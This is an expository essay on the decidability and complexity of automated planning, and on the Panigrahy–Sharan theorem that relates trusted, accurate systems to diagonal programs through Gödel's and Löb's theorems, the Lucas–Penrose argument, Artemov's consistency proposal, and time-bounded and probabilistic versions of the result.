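*Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) gives the fullest account. It also covers delete lists and negative preconditions (facts that must be false). In the table, "semi-decidable" excludes problems that are also decidable.

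| Names in the language | Start state and operators | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many constants, no function symbols | Any operators | Decidable |
| Function symbols | Any operators, even with no delete lists and at most one precondition, which is not negative | Semi-decidable |
| Function symbols | No delete lists or negative preconditions, and strict limits on how facts and goals depend on one another | Decidable |
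| Infinitely many constants, no function symbols | Infinite start state | Semi-decidable |
| Infinitely many constants, no function symbols | Finite start state, with delete lists or negative preconditions | Semi-decidable |
| Infinitely many constants, no function symbols | Finite start state, without delete lists or negative preconditions | Decidable |

In the first row, there are finitely many names, so there are finitely many possible facts and finitely many states. For example, ten blocks give 100 facts of the form "x is on y", including impossible ones such as a block being on itself, so there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. A search that records the states it has visited must therefore end, even if it takes far too long in practice.

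The second row is more surprising because its operators are so weak. Each requires at most one fact and never makes a fact false. But with function symbols, a single fact can contain an entire configuration. For the small program above, we could use facts of the form "the run reaches line 1 with x = 4". Each operator then needs only one such fact as its precondition and adds the fact for the next configuration. Old facts stay true, which causes no errors because the run did reach those configurations.

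Erol and his colleagues proved the result by translating planning without delete lists or negative preconditions into logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from rules. An operator that requires B and adds A becomes the rule "A if B". A plan for a goal exists exactly when the goal follows from the rules, so known results about logic programs also apply to planning.

The last two rows of the table show that the answer to Chapman's open question depends on the operators. If the operators can neither delete facts nor require them to be false, extra facts never block a plan. All the names that the problem doesn't mention are then interchangeable, so one spare name can stand for all of them, which leaves a finite problem. With delete lists or negative preconditions, this argument fails and the problem becomes undecidable. The 1995 table is a better guide than the earlier conference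 paper, which stated more simply that planning is decidable if and only if the language has finitely many ground terms.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that, even with function symbols, it remains decidable whether a plan exists within a given number of moves.

### Propositional planning is decidable but hard

In propositional planning, the user lists every relevant condition in advance, and each is either true or false. There are no variables, and n conditions give at most 2ⁿ states. A planner for this language can be accurate and complete, and people can trust it because they can check that a search of finitely many states is correct. The planning theorem doesn't apply here because it depends on unlimited state spaces. Panigrahy and Sharan have a separate result about how long finite searches take.

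The running time can still be enormous. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on running time.

To see why so little memory is enough, suppose there are 300 conditions, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. If there is a plan, there is one that never visits the same state twice, so we only need to consider plans of at most 2³⁰⁰ moves. The algorithm tries every possible state as the middle of the plan, and checks whether half the moves are enough to get there from the start and the other half are enough to get from there to the goal. It does each of these checks in the same way, and after 300 halvings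 it only has to check single moves. It stores only a few states for each halving, or a few dozen kilobytes in total. It can still take a very long time, because it may try astronomically many middle states.

For the other half of the proof, Bylander reused essentially the same translation from programs, but with a limited tape. Each combination of a machine rule and a tape square becomes an operator, so a machine that uses only polynomially many squares needs only polynomially many operators. Planning with limited memory is therefore PSPACE-complete, by the same construction that makes it undecidable when memory is unlimited.

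Simplifying the operators doesn't always make the problem easier. It remains PSPACE-complete even if every operator has at most two positive preconditions and two effects. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if operators have no preconditions, or if each has a single effect and no negative preconditions. Bylander showed that a slightly modified version of stacking blocks falls into the last category. For operators with one precondition and one effect, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of well-known puzzles and scheduling problems, but its exact difficulty is still open.

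### Numbers, task hierarchies and knowledge

Many practical problems involve quantities such as fuel or money, and an unlimited quantity can act as a counter in a counter machine. In simple numeric planning, each action adds fixed amounts to some whole-number variables, and its preconditions compare weighted sums of the variables with fixed numbers. Earlier researchers had found the problem decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three. It is also undecidable with two numeric variables and a single true-or-false condition.

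Helal and Lakemeyer showed that planning is decidable when a problem has exactly two numeric variables and nothing else. In one of their examples, x and y both start at zero. The first action adds 1 to y and is possible only while x is at most 0. The second adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y, and is possible only while y is at least 1. After the second action, x is positive, so the first is no longer possible. Every plan therefore consists of some number of uses of the first action followed by at most as many uses of the second.

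In general, the preconditions divide the plane of possible values into finitely many regions, each with the same actions available throughout. The points at which a plan can leave a region form patterns with regular spacing, such as 5, 10, 15 and so on. A search can handle a whole pattern as one item, so finitely many items cover infinitely many states. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that their search always ends.

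Small differences in what a numeric planning problem allows can therefore determine whether it is decidable. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* notes that simple numeric planning remains undecidable even if each condition may involve only one variable. But planning becomes decidable if actions only increase or decrease a quantity by an unspecified amount and conditions can test only whether it is zero. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) attributes this decidability to the description being too coarse for exact counting.

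Planning can be undecidable even if the world has finitely many states. In hierarchical planning, the user specifies tasks to carry out and methods for breaking them down. For instance, "travel to New York" might become "buy a ticket", "go to the airport" and "board the plane". A plan counts only if it results from breaking down the original tasks. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that whether such a plan exists is semi-decidable but not decidable, even without variables.

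Erol and his colleagues start their proof from two grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of letters. No program can determine, for every pair of grammars of a certain common type, whether some string belongs to both. They turn each grammar's rules into methods and its letters into actions. A "turn" condition makes the grammars alternate, and the second must always match the letter the first has just produced. A plan exists exactly when the grammars share a string. With an alphabet of two letters, the proof needs only three true-or-false conditions, so the world has at most eight states. The list of unfinished tasks provides the unlimited memory because it can grow without end. In Panigrahy and Sharan's terms, a state would have to include that list, so the state space would be infinite.

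Hierarchical planning becomes decidable if no task can lead back to itself, as in manufacturing, where workers build components and then combine them. It is also decidable if the planner must finish each task before starting the next, because it can then no longer alternate between two grammars. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that letting the planner insert extra actions anywhere also makes the problem decidable, because this limits the length of the shortest solution.

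Epistemic planning deals with what people or machines know, as when a group wants to share a secret without an eavesdropper learning it. A state consists of possible situations and links showing which other situations an agent considers possible in each one. Researchers have known since 2011 that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether a plan exists. In the case that remained open, actions change only what agents know, and whether an action is possible depends at most on what agents know about the facts, not on what they know about each other's knowledge.

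In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) proved that this case is undecidable too, by translating Post's tile puzzle into it. The state contains two chains of possible situations, one spelling the upper halves of the tiles and the other the lower halves. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a tile and lengthens the chains. In the second stage, each action removes the last symbol from each chain, which works only if the two symbols match. The plan succeeds if it removes every symbol. As in the hierarchical case, the number of facts never grows, but the description of what an agent considers possible can grow without limit.

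The proof covers groups of two or more agents, whatever rules their knowledge follows. With a single agent, it applies only if the agent may fail to know that it doesn't know something. Achilleos also considers a single agent that always knows what it doesn't know. For such an agent, actions can only eliminate possibilities, so no plan needs more actions than there were possibilities at the start, and an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists.

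## Why someone who trusts the system can prove what it cannot

People who trust an accurate planner can prove that the planning problem built from its diagonal program has no solution. Anyone can verify that the problem has no solution if the planner is accurate, and people who trust the planner accept that it is accurate.

### A conditional and a premise

If A is accurate, then self_Turing_program never stops on its own text. The program stops only after A outputs "does not halt" for it, which would make that output false. Even someone who believes that A is full of errors can accept this conditional argument.

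People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can conclude that the program never stops. A sceptic can conclude only that if A is accurate, the program never stops. In the planning version, the same reasoning lets people who trust A conclude that no sequence of moves reaches the goal.

A may also be able to derive that if A is accurate, the program runs forever. If A is a language model, it could print the whole argument and then output "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan write that A "cannot prove" that the program runs forever, but their construction restricts only A's answer. If A relied on the premise that it is accurate and answered "does not halt", the program would stop, making both the answer and the premise false. People can safely use the same premise to conclude that the program runs forever, because the program responds to A's output and not to theirs.

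The proof needs only part of the premise, namely that if A outputs "does not halt" for this one program, the program never halts. Some systems cannot prove even this much about themselves.

### A system that searches for proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if a statement is true of 0, and its being true of any number implies that it is true of the next, then it is true of every number.

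Let A be a system that takes a program and an input and alternates between two tasks. It runs the program on the input one step at a time and outputs "halts" if the program stops. It also checks every possible text, shortest first, and outputs "does not halt" if it finds a correct PA proof that the program never stops on that input. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) describes a similar search program and estimates that a good student could write it in about a month.

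A is accurate exactly when PA is consistent. A's "halts" answers are always right, because A gives them only after the program has stopped. A's "does not halt" answers are right if PA is consistent. Suppose PA proved that a program never stops, when in fact it stops after 5,000 steps. PA can verify any finished run step by step, so it would also prove that the program stops, a contradiction. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so A would output "does not halt" for some programs that take a very long time to stop.

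If PA is consistent, A never finishes on its own diagonal program. With a time limit, it would output "don't know". To prove that the diagonal program never stops, we need a proof that PA is consistent.

ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics, proves that there is a set of all whole numbers and that PA's axioms are true of it. PA's rules of inference lead only from true statements to true statements, so every theorem of PA is true of the whole numbers. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. Someone who reasons in ZFC can therefore prove that A is accurate and that its diagonal program runs forever. This proof relies on ZFC's axioms, which are assumed, rather than on trust in A.

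Now suppose A searches for ZFC proofs instead. It has a new diagonal program, and someone who reasons only in ZFC can prove only that if ZFC is consistent, the program never stops. To prove that the program never stops, they must add an assumption. They could assume that ZFC is consistent, or they could adopt one of the stronger axioms that set theorists study, under which enormous infinite sets exist. One of the weakest of these, that an inaccessible cardinal exists, implies that ZFC is consistent.

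Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, partly because nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of heavy use. This is much like trusting a piece of software because it has worked for years. Such a record may be a good reason for trust, but it isn't a proof from weaker assumptions.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The extra assumption is necessary because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The example above contains most of the theorem's proof.

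PA can prove that if PA is consistent, then A's diagonal program never stops. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that the program never stops. A would eventually find this proof and output "does not halt", and the program would stop. PA would then also prove that the program stops, by verifying the finished run, which contradicts the first proof. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. defuse.ca's *A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (2024) gives essentially the same argument for ZFC.

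An inconsistent system proves its own consistency, since it proves everything. A PA proof of the standard formula for PA's consistency would be a reason to stop using PA.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in the 1950s, is more general. It states that, for any particular sentence φ, a system like PA can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that the system is consistent, and by Löb's theorem, a system that proves this statement also proves 0 = 1.

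When φ is the statement that A's diagonal program never stops, PA cannot prove even the reduced premise, which was all the outsider needed: that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. If it could, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove φ, and we have just seen that this would make PA inconsistent.

Fenner proves Löb's theorem with a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose the system proves that if φ is provable, then φ. The following argument can take place inside the system:

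1. Assume that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable, because L is equivalent to it.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a finite computation. Together with step 1, this makes φ provable.
3. By the supposition, φ follows. So if L is provable, then φ.
4. That is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. The system can verify its own proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. With step 3, it proves φ.

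Löb's theorem also guarantees that some programs can find proofs about themselves. Let K be a program that searches for a PA proof that K stops, stops if it finds one, and otherwise runs forever. K's code alone seems compatible with either outcome. But PA proves that if "K stops" is provable, then K stops, since K will find the proof. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that K stops, so K does find a proof and stop. A system that searches for PA proofs has no difficulty with a program that does what the system predicts, only with one that does the opposite.

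Levine describes a use of Löb's theorem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason not to. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, PA proves by Löb's theorem that both cooperate, so each finds a proof and cooperates, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever.

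### When the trust is mistaken

People may trust a system that isn't accurate, in which case their proof fails. In 1902, Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that the logical system on which Frege had built arithmetic was inconsistent. Someone who had trusted a version of A that searched for proofs in Frege's system would have "proved" that its diagonal program never stops. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one, so A would have found a proof of it and the program would have stopped.

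Panigrahy and Sharan allow that people may trust a system mistakenly. This doesn't undermine their theorem, which covers only systems that really are accurate. But people can't know from their trust alone that their system is accurate. Without assuming that it is, they can prove only that their conclusion holds if the system is accurate.

How far this weakens the result depends on what we count as a "provably correct solution". Since trust may have any basis, someone who assumes that A is accurate because of a coin toss, and happens to be right, counts as having solved the problem, which seems too generous. But every proof starts from assumed axioms, and we still call a proof in ZFC a proof. The case for calling the outsider's argument a solution is strong when its premise is a theorem of a widely accepted system, as with PA and ZFC, and weak when its premise is a guess, though the theorem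 applies equally to both.

An engineer who is only 99% sure that A is accurate should still be at least 99% sure that the program never stops, because A's accuracy implies it, and for most purposes that confidence is as good as a proof.

### People as the system, and machines as the outsider

People have the same kind of blind spot. Suppose a lamp stays on unless Alice predicts that it will stay on forever, in which case it goes out at once. If Alice never makes false predictions, she cannot make this one, so the lamp stays on. Bob, who trusts Alice, can correctly predict that it will stay on forever. Alice can follow Bob's reasoning and may privately agree with it, but announcing the conclusion would make it false.

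Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, makes a similar point with sentences. For any machine M, we can construct a sentence that is true exactly if M never outputs it. Either M outputs the sentence and is wrong, or the sentence is a truth that M never outputs. We can try replacing M with a person's name. Aaronson notes that the two cases may differ, because we can define a machine's output precisely by examining its inner workings, but whether we can do this for a person depends on what goes on in the brain. Alice's lamp avoids this problem because it needs only a microphone, but it is a physical device, not a mathematical statement.

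A machine can also be the outsider. Suppose B is a proof-searching system like A, with the added axiom that PA is consistent. B finds the short proof that A's diagonal program never stops and outputs "does not halt", which is correct if PA is consistent. B's only advantage over A is this premise about A. So the gap that Panigrahy and Sharan found is between a system and an outsider who trusts it, whether the outsider is a person or a machine.

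A can't simply trust itself. Logicians can write a formal system F that consists of PA and an axiom stating that F, including this axiom, is consistent. F then proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Adding only the axiom that PA is consistent, by contrast, gives a useful new system.

Two consistent formal systems of this kind cannot trust each other in this sense either, though one can trust the other. Suppose F and G both contain PA, and each proves that the other is consistent. If F were inconsistent, G could prove that it was, because a proof of a contradiction can be checked in finitely many steps. But G also proves that F is consistent, so G would be inconsistent too. F can therefore prove that if F is inconsistent, so is G. Since F also proves that G is consistent, it proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. The same argument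 shows that G is inconsistent.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas in 1961 and Penrose in 1989 used similar mathematics to argue for a much larger conclusion, that the human mind does something no computer can do. In Aaronson's summary of the argument, no computer working within a fixed formal system F can prove a certain sentence G(F), but humans can "see" that it is true. In the example above, G(F) could be the statement that A's diagonal program never stops.

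Aaronson replies that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, and that F itself can prove the equivalence. Seeing that G(F) is true therefore means seeing that F is consistent, and the claim that people can do this looks much less plausible when put that way. It isn't clear which systems they are supposed to be able to do it for (PA, ZFC, or ZFC with axioms about enormous sets), or whether everybody can do it or only very good mathematicians. Even Frege, a very good logician, was wrong about the consistency of his own system.

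If humans may assume that F is consistent, it is only fair to let a computer assume it too, and then the computer can also prove G(F). Without that assumption, both can prove only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. Aaronson illustrates this with a joke test for telling humans from machines. The first question is whether you believe G(F), and the second is whether you are a human or a machine. If you say yes to the first and then say you are a machine, you fail, on the grounds that you can't have reached your correct answer in the proper way.

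A defender of Penrose might reply that people understand why F is consistent, whereas a machine with an extra axiom only follows a rule. Aaronson regards this as an old argument about consciousness, to which Gödel's theorem adds nothing. That seems right, because the proofs concern what a system outputs. Someone who thinks that outputs leave out what matters about a mind needs a different argument.

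Penrose also held that the brain exploits physical processes that no computer can simulate, and that a still-undiscovered theory of quantum gravity would explain them. Aaronson objects that a finite, though absurdly large, table could in principle store a person's responses to every question anyone might ask them in a million years. The interesting question would then be whether a reasonably small program can simulate a person, which neither Gödel nor Turing settled.

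Panigrahy and Sharan's claim avoids most of these difficulties because it is much narrower. Lucas and Penrose needed people to know that the relevant machine is consistent, and Panigrahy and Sharan make this knowledge an assumption of their theorem, which they call trust. Lucas and Penrose also compared the human mind with every possible machine, whereas the 2026 theorem compares one system at a time with the people who trust it, and a different instance separates them each time. The theorem is compatible with the view that people are machines, and its proof doesn't require the outsider to be human. Only the name "human-level reasoning" suggests otherwise, and it unfortunately encourages readers to confuse the theorem with the older argument.

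According to Aaronson, Turing remarked that a machine cannot be both intelligent and infallible, and that there are theorems that prove almost this. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is close to being such a theorem, with trust as an additional condition.

### Repairing the system

Since we know which instance A misses, we could store the answer. Let A' be a system that outputs "does not halt" for A's diagonal program and otherwise behaves like A. If A is accurate, that answer is correct, because A's diagonal program contains A and not A', so the change doesn't affect it. But A' misses its own diagonal program. Panigrahy and Sharan observe that retraining the system to solve the missed instance "only pushes the problem one step further".

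If A searches for PA proofs, a more powerful repair is to add as an axiom the premise that PA is consistent. The new system then solves A's diagonal program and infinitely many other instances that A could not. For this A, adding the missed instance as an axiom works just as well, because PA proves that PA is consistent if and only if the diagonal program runs forever.

We have to be careful about which axioms we add, because a false axiom may never lead to a contradiction. Fenner notes that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that the diagonal program halts. A system that answered "halts" based on proofs from these axioms would be inaccurate.

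Each repair also requires a little more trust. The accuracy of the repaired system depends on the consistency of PA together with the new axiom, and this doesn't follow from the consistency of PA alone. But someone who believes that PA's axioms are true, and not merely consistent, can already conclude that the extended system is consistent. If the axioms are true, then PA is consistent, so the new axiom is true as well, and a system with only true axioms is consistent. The same reasoning applies to later repairs.

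Repeating the repair gives an endless series of systems, each with an axiom stating that the one before is consistent. We can combine all of them into a single system. Every proof in the combined system uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some system in the series. But a program can still list all the combined system's axioms, so the combined system has its own diagonal program. We can begin again by adding the axiom that the combined system is consistent.

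Turing studied how far this could go in his doctoral work, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Ordinals are numbers that continue past the infinite sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next is ω, which labels the combined system, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and further. Turing found that for every program that never halts, the series can be set up so that the system at stage ω + 1 proves that the program never halts. A single step beyond the infinite series therefore seems to overcome the halting problem.

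The catch is that the result depends on how we set up the series. To define the system at stage ω, we need a program that lists the earlier stages, and many different programs can do this. To prove that a program P never halts, we write a listing program that produces stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while running P in the background. If P ever halts, the listing program switches to an entry that gives the system at stage ω an axiom stating its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that would make the system inconsistent. So the system at stage ω is consistent only if P never halts, and PA can prove this. At stage ω + 1 we add the axiom that the system at stage ω is consistent, so the new system can prove that P never halts.

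The listing program lists the stages correctly only if P never stops, so to choose the right program we must already know whether P stops. The repaired system proves the statement only because we have hidden it in the description of the axioms.

Solomon Feferman extended Turing's work in 1962, using a stronger premise at each step, roughly that the previous system proves only true statements. He showed that these progressions can reach every true statement of arithmetic. They have the same weakness as Turing's, because no program can reliably tell the legitimate descriptions of infinite stages from the others. A series generated entirely by a program always misses some diagonal program, while any other series needs someone or something outside it to supply correct choices.

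Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, applies the same idea to a series of ever larger AI models. Each model has an internal formal theory, and if every theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, each theory leaves some sentence undecided. Majumdar concludes that each model leaves some task unsolved, but this assumes that the models settle logical questions only by proof in their internal theories. A model might also reach the right answer another way. Panigrahy and Sharan's argument doesn't need this assumption, because it works directly with the system's outputs.

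### Whether arithmetic can verify its own consistency

In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem but challenges its usual reading, arguing that the formula in the theorem is stronger than what mathematicians originally meant by consistency. On this view, PA can verify its own consistency.

We can number all possible proofs. The standard formula is the single statement that, for every number n, proof n does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite list of statements that proof 0 does not end in 0 = 1, that proof 1 does not, and so on. PA proves each statement on the list, since each requires only checking one finite text. But that alone would not show that PA verifies its own consistency, because an outsider would still have to notice that PA can prove every statement on the list.

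Artemov therefore requires something stronger than a proof of each item, called a selector proof. It consists of a program, the selector, that takes any n and produces a PA proof of item n, together with a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that for some lists PA proves every item but has no selector proof.

Given a proof, the selector for consistency first measures how complex its formulas are. For any fixed limit on complexity, PA can define truth for the formulas below that limit. The selector uses a definition that covers the proof's formulas to show that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it can't be the last line. No single definition covers formulas of every complexity, so longer and more complicated proofs require more and more of PA's axioms. Artemov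 argues, using a lemma of Gadsby's, that Gödel's theorem excludes only selector proofs that use a fixed finite part of PA.

In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), an exchange on a mailing list for logicians, the philosopher Riki Heck criticized an earlier version of the proposal. Heck pointed out that a very weak system can prove, of any theory T with a little arithmetic, that T proves every item on its own list. This holds even if T is inconsistent. For any number n, if proof n does not end in 0 = 1, T can confirm this by checking. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that proof n does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov replied that Heck had misread the proposal and that he had rejected this notion of consistency in the paper itself. Heck answered that the proof in the paper was still an informal proof of the same thing.

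The 2026 paper deals with the problem by requiring an acceptable selector proof to formalise an informal proof that is itself sound. Artemov describes a selector that exploits Heck's trick and excludes it because it does not come from a genuine argument for consistency. He concedes that this requires a judgement that no formal check can make, but replies that the standard approach does too, because logicians have to judge which formula really expresses consistency.

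That reply is fair in a debate about what Gödel's theorem means, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that a machine could certify itself. An inconsistent system can pass the formal part of the test, so the certificate has value only to someone who has examined and accepted the informal argument. That person still needs the trust that the selector proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

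Panigrahy and Sharan's result would hold even if Artemov were right about everything. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, as Artemov stresses, so a system that searches for PA proofs would give the same outputs and still find no proof that its diagonal program runs forever.

We could change the system so that it also accepts selector proofs. It could then answer "does not halt" without a PA proof that the program never stops, as long as it found a selector for the list "the program has not stopped after 1 step", "the program has not stopped after 2 steps" and so on. PA has such a selector proof for A's diagonal program, so the new system would solve it. But going from the list to the answer amounts to trusting PA's proofs, and PA cannot justify that step. The new system is another repaired version of A and has its own diagonal program.

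PA cannot prove, even in the weaker sense of a selector proof, the consistency of the first repaired system, which is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. Artemov reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of that system's consistency.

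## Time limits, randomness and probabilities

The systems in the proofs so far had no time limit, and most were deterministic. Practical systems have deadlines and often make random choices, and many give probabilities instead of definite answers. Panigrahy and Sharan prove versions of their result for all of these cases.

### Halting within a time limit

In time-bounded halting, the system receives a program, an input and a number T, and has to determine whether the program halts on that input within T steps. Its possible outputs are "halts in time", "does not halt in time" and "don't know". The diagonal program for this task has T written into its text:

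```
Turing_T(P, I):
    run A on (P, I, T)
    if A outputs "does not halt in time":
        stop
    otherwise:
        loop forever
```

As before, self_Turing_T(P) is Turing_T(P, P), and we run this program on its own text. It takes a few more steps than A, because it has to read A's output and then stop. Let c be the number of extra steps.

Suppose T is 1,000,000 and c is 10. Whether the output "does not halt in time" is true then depends on when A produces it:

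| Step at which A outputs "does not halt in time" | Step at which the program stops | A's output |
|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 999,010 | False |
| 999,990 | 1,000,000 | False |
| 999,991 | 1,000,001 | True |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000,011 | True |

If A output "halts in time" at any step, it would be wrong, because the program would then loop forever. So an accurate A that runs for at most T − c steps, here 999,990, must output "don't know".

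People who trust A can still prove that the program does not halt within T steps, using the same argument as in the unbounded case. The proof is equally short whether T is a million or 10¹⁰⁰, which is why Panigrahy and Sharan call it "constant-sized".

The last two rows of the table have no counterpart in the version without a time limit. In that version, the program halts whenever A outputs "does not halt", so the output is false however long A takes. With a deadline, A's output can be correct if A answers so late that the program stops just after the deadline.

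A system with no time limit can therefore solve every instance by running the given program for T steps and checking whether it has stopped. On its own diagonal program, the system is still running the simulation at step T, so it correctly outputs "does not halt in time" after the deadline. This system is accurate and complete, and anyone who understands it will trust it. But the theorem first states, with no condition on running time, that an accurate, trusted, deterministic system cannot be a human-level reasoning system for time-bounded halting. Taken literally, that is wrong. The more specific statement that follows, with the bound T − c, is correct. It shows that no accurate, trusted system with a fixed time limit can be human-level for this task, because a system that always finishes within B steps must abstain on its diagonal program for T = B + c.

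Trust also matters less here. A sceptic can settle the question by running the program for T steps, and may not need that many. If A outputs "don't know" after 500,000 steps, the sceptic can run A, see this output, and read in the program's code that an endless loop follows. Trust only saves running those steps. The same is true of the original diagonal program if A is deterministic and always finishes, because anyone could then establish the result by waiting for A. Trust is still valuable if A would take years to finish.

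Arguments of this kind are almost as old as the study of running times. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states, roughly, that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The usual proof is by contradiction. If a machine could predict, faster than the theorem allows, what programs will do within a time limit, someone could use it to build a program that does the opposite of what the machine predicts for that program. Panigrahy and Sharan add to this argument the short proof available to people who trust the predictor.

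### Reachability in a finite graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and connections between them, called edges. In the reachability problem, the system must determine whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. Panigrahy and Sharan define the graph with a program that lists the neighbours of any given vertex, so a short program can describe an enormous graph.

Halting translates to reachability as it did to planning, with configurations as vertices and steps as edges. In T steps, the diagonal program passes through a single chain of about T vertices, and the target vertex is reachable only if the program stops in time. This gives the reachability theorem. For every accurate, trusted, deterministic system and every T, there is a graph of size T on which the system must output "don't know" if it runs for at most T − c steps, although a constant-sized proof shows that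 the target is unreachable.

Plain breadth-first search takes about a million requests on a chain of a million vertices, so its running time is proportional to T. The theorem's lower bound is also close to T. An accurate system can therefore hardly do better than plain search on its own diagonal graph, even if it is much faster on other graphs. A different system might solve the same graph at once, for instance because its developers had stored the answer.

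This hardly matters for a graph with a million vertices, which an ordinary computer can search very quickly. It matters for graphs that have a short description but far too many vertices to search, such as those in large propositional planning problems. Systems can handle such problems only by finding shortcuts, like the one for the sliding puzzle. For every accurate system, some graphs of this size have a shortcut that the people who trust the system can use but the system cannot. If the problem instead came with a complete list of edges, reading the list would take about T steps, and the theorem would be of little interest.

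A mirror version, in which a path exists, requires an accurate A that always finishes within T steps. The program runs A on the question of whether the program itself always halts within T + c steps. It loops forever if A outputs "always halts in time" and stops otherwise. With the numbers used above, the limit in the question is 1,000,010 steps. The output "always halts in time" would be false, so an accurate A never gives it. Because A always finishes by step 1,000,000, the program stops by step 1,000,010.

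Panigrahy and Sharan write that "humans can provably find a path" in such a graph, but their short proof shows only that a path exists. That is enough for the reachability problem, where the answer is yes or no. A solution to a planning problem must list the moves themselves, and to write them down someone would have to follow A's run for up to a million steps.

### Systems that make random choices

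In program verification, random behavior does not make a system harder to contradict, because a trace of one possible run ending in the wrong output is enough. For the question of whether a program halts on one particular input, Panigrahy and Sharan use the mirror program again, with three possible answers: the program always halts, halts for some random choices but not others, or never halts.

Suppose that A, given the mirror program and its own text, outputs "always halts" once in a thousand runs and "don't know" the rest of the time. The mirror program runs A, so it loops forever once in a thousand runs, and A is wrong whenever it outputs "always halts". An accurate A must therefore give this output with probability zero, as in program verification. If such an A always finishes, the mirror program always halts.

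The false output would usually look right. The run of A that a user sees and the run inside the program use separate random choices. A user who saw "always halts" and then started the program would see it stop 999 times out of 1,000. The output is still false, because "always halts" means that every possible run stops.

Allowing A to make rare errors would change little. If A were allowed to answer each question wrongly with probability at most one in a million, it could output "always halts" for this program in at most one run in a million, because that answer would still be false whenever A gave it. A more lenient standard would have to give A credit for its uncertainty.

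### Two meanings of calibration

Panigrahy and Sharan propose such a standard, which they call calibration. If A has a probability p above zero of outputting "halts" for a program, the program's own probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. For example, if A outputs "halts" in 60% of its runs, the program must halt with a probability between 35% and 85%. The same rule applies to the output "does not halt" and the program's probability of not halting. A system that always abstains on a program satisfies the definition for that program.

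Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match the share of claims that turn out to be true. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that if a well-calibrated model is 70% confident on a set of questions, it should get about 70% of them right. *Logical Induction* (2016), which develops a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, describes calibration in the same way. Of the statements given a probability near p, a share of about p should be true.

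The usual standard of calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over many questions. A forecaster can meet it and still be badly wrong about one program, because one error among ten thousand forecasts hardly affects the frequencies. *Logical Induction* points out that a reasoner can also cheat by assigning 80% to statements it is sure of, to raise the share of true statements among its 80% forecasts. Panigrahy and Sharan instead treat the frequency of A's outputs as its forecast, and require that forecast to be roughly right for every program. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a language model that is calibrated only in the usual sense.

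An accurate system can fail to be calibrated, even though they introduce calibration as a looser form of accuracy. Suppose a program always halts, and A outputs "halts" in 10% of its runs and "don't know" in the rest. A has made no errors, but it is not calibrated, because the program's halting probability of 100% is too far from 10%. A calibrated system, however, can make errors, since it may output "halts" in up to a quarter of its runs on a program that never halts. If the system and the program are both deterministic, all the probabilities are 0 or 1 and the two standards agree.

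### A program that estimates how often A outputs "halts"

The earlier diagonal programs do not rule out a calibrated system. For example, suppose a program runs A once on the program's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and stops otherwise. If A outputs "halts" in half of its runs and abstains in the other half, the program halts with probability one half, and A is perfectly calibrated. Any probability of outputting "halts" from 0.375 to 0.625 would be close enough.

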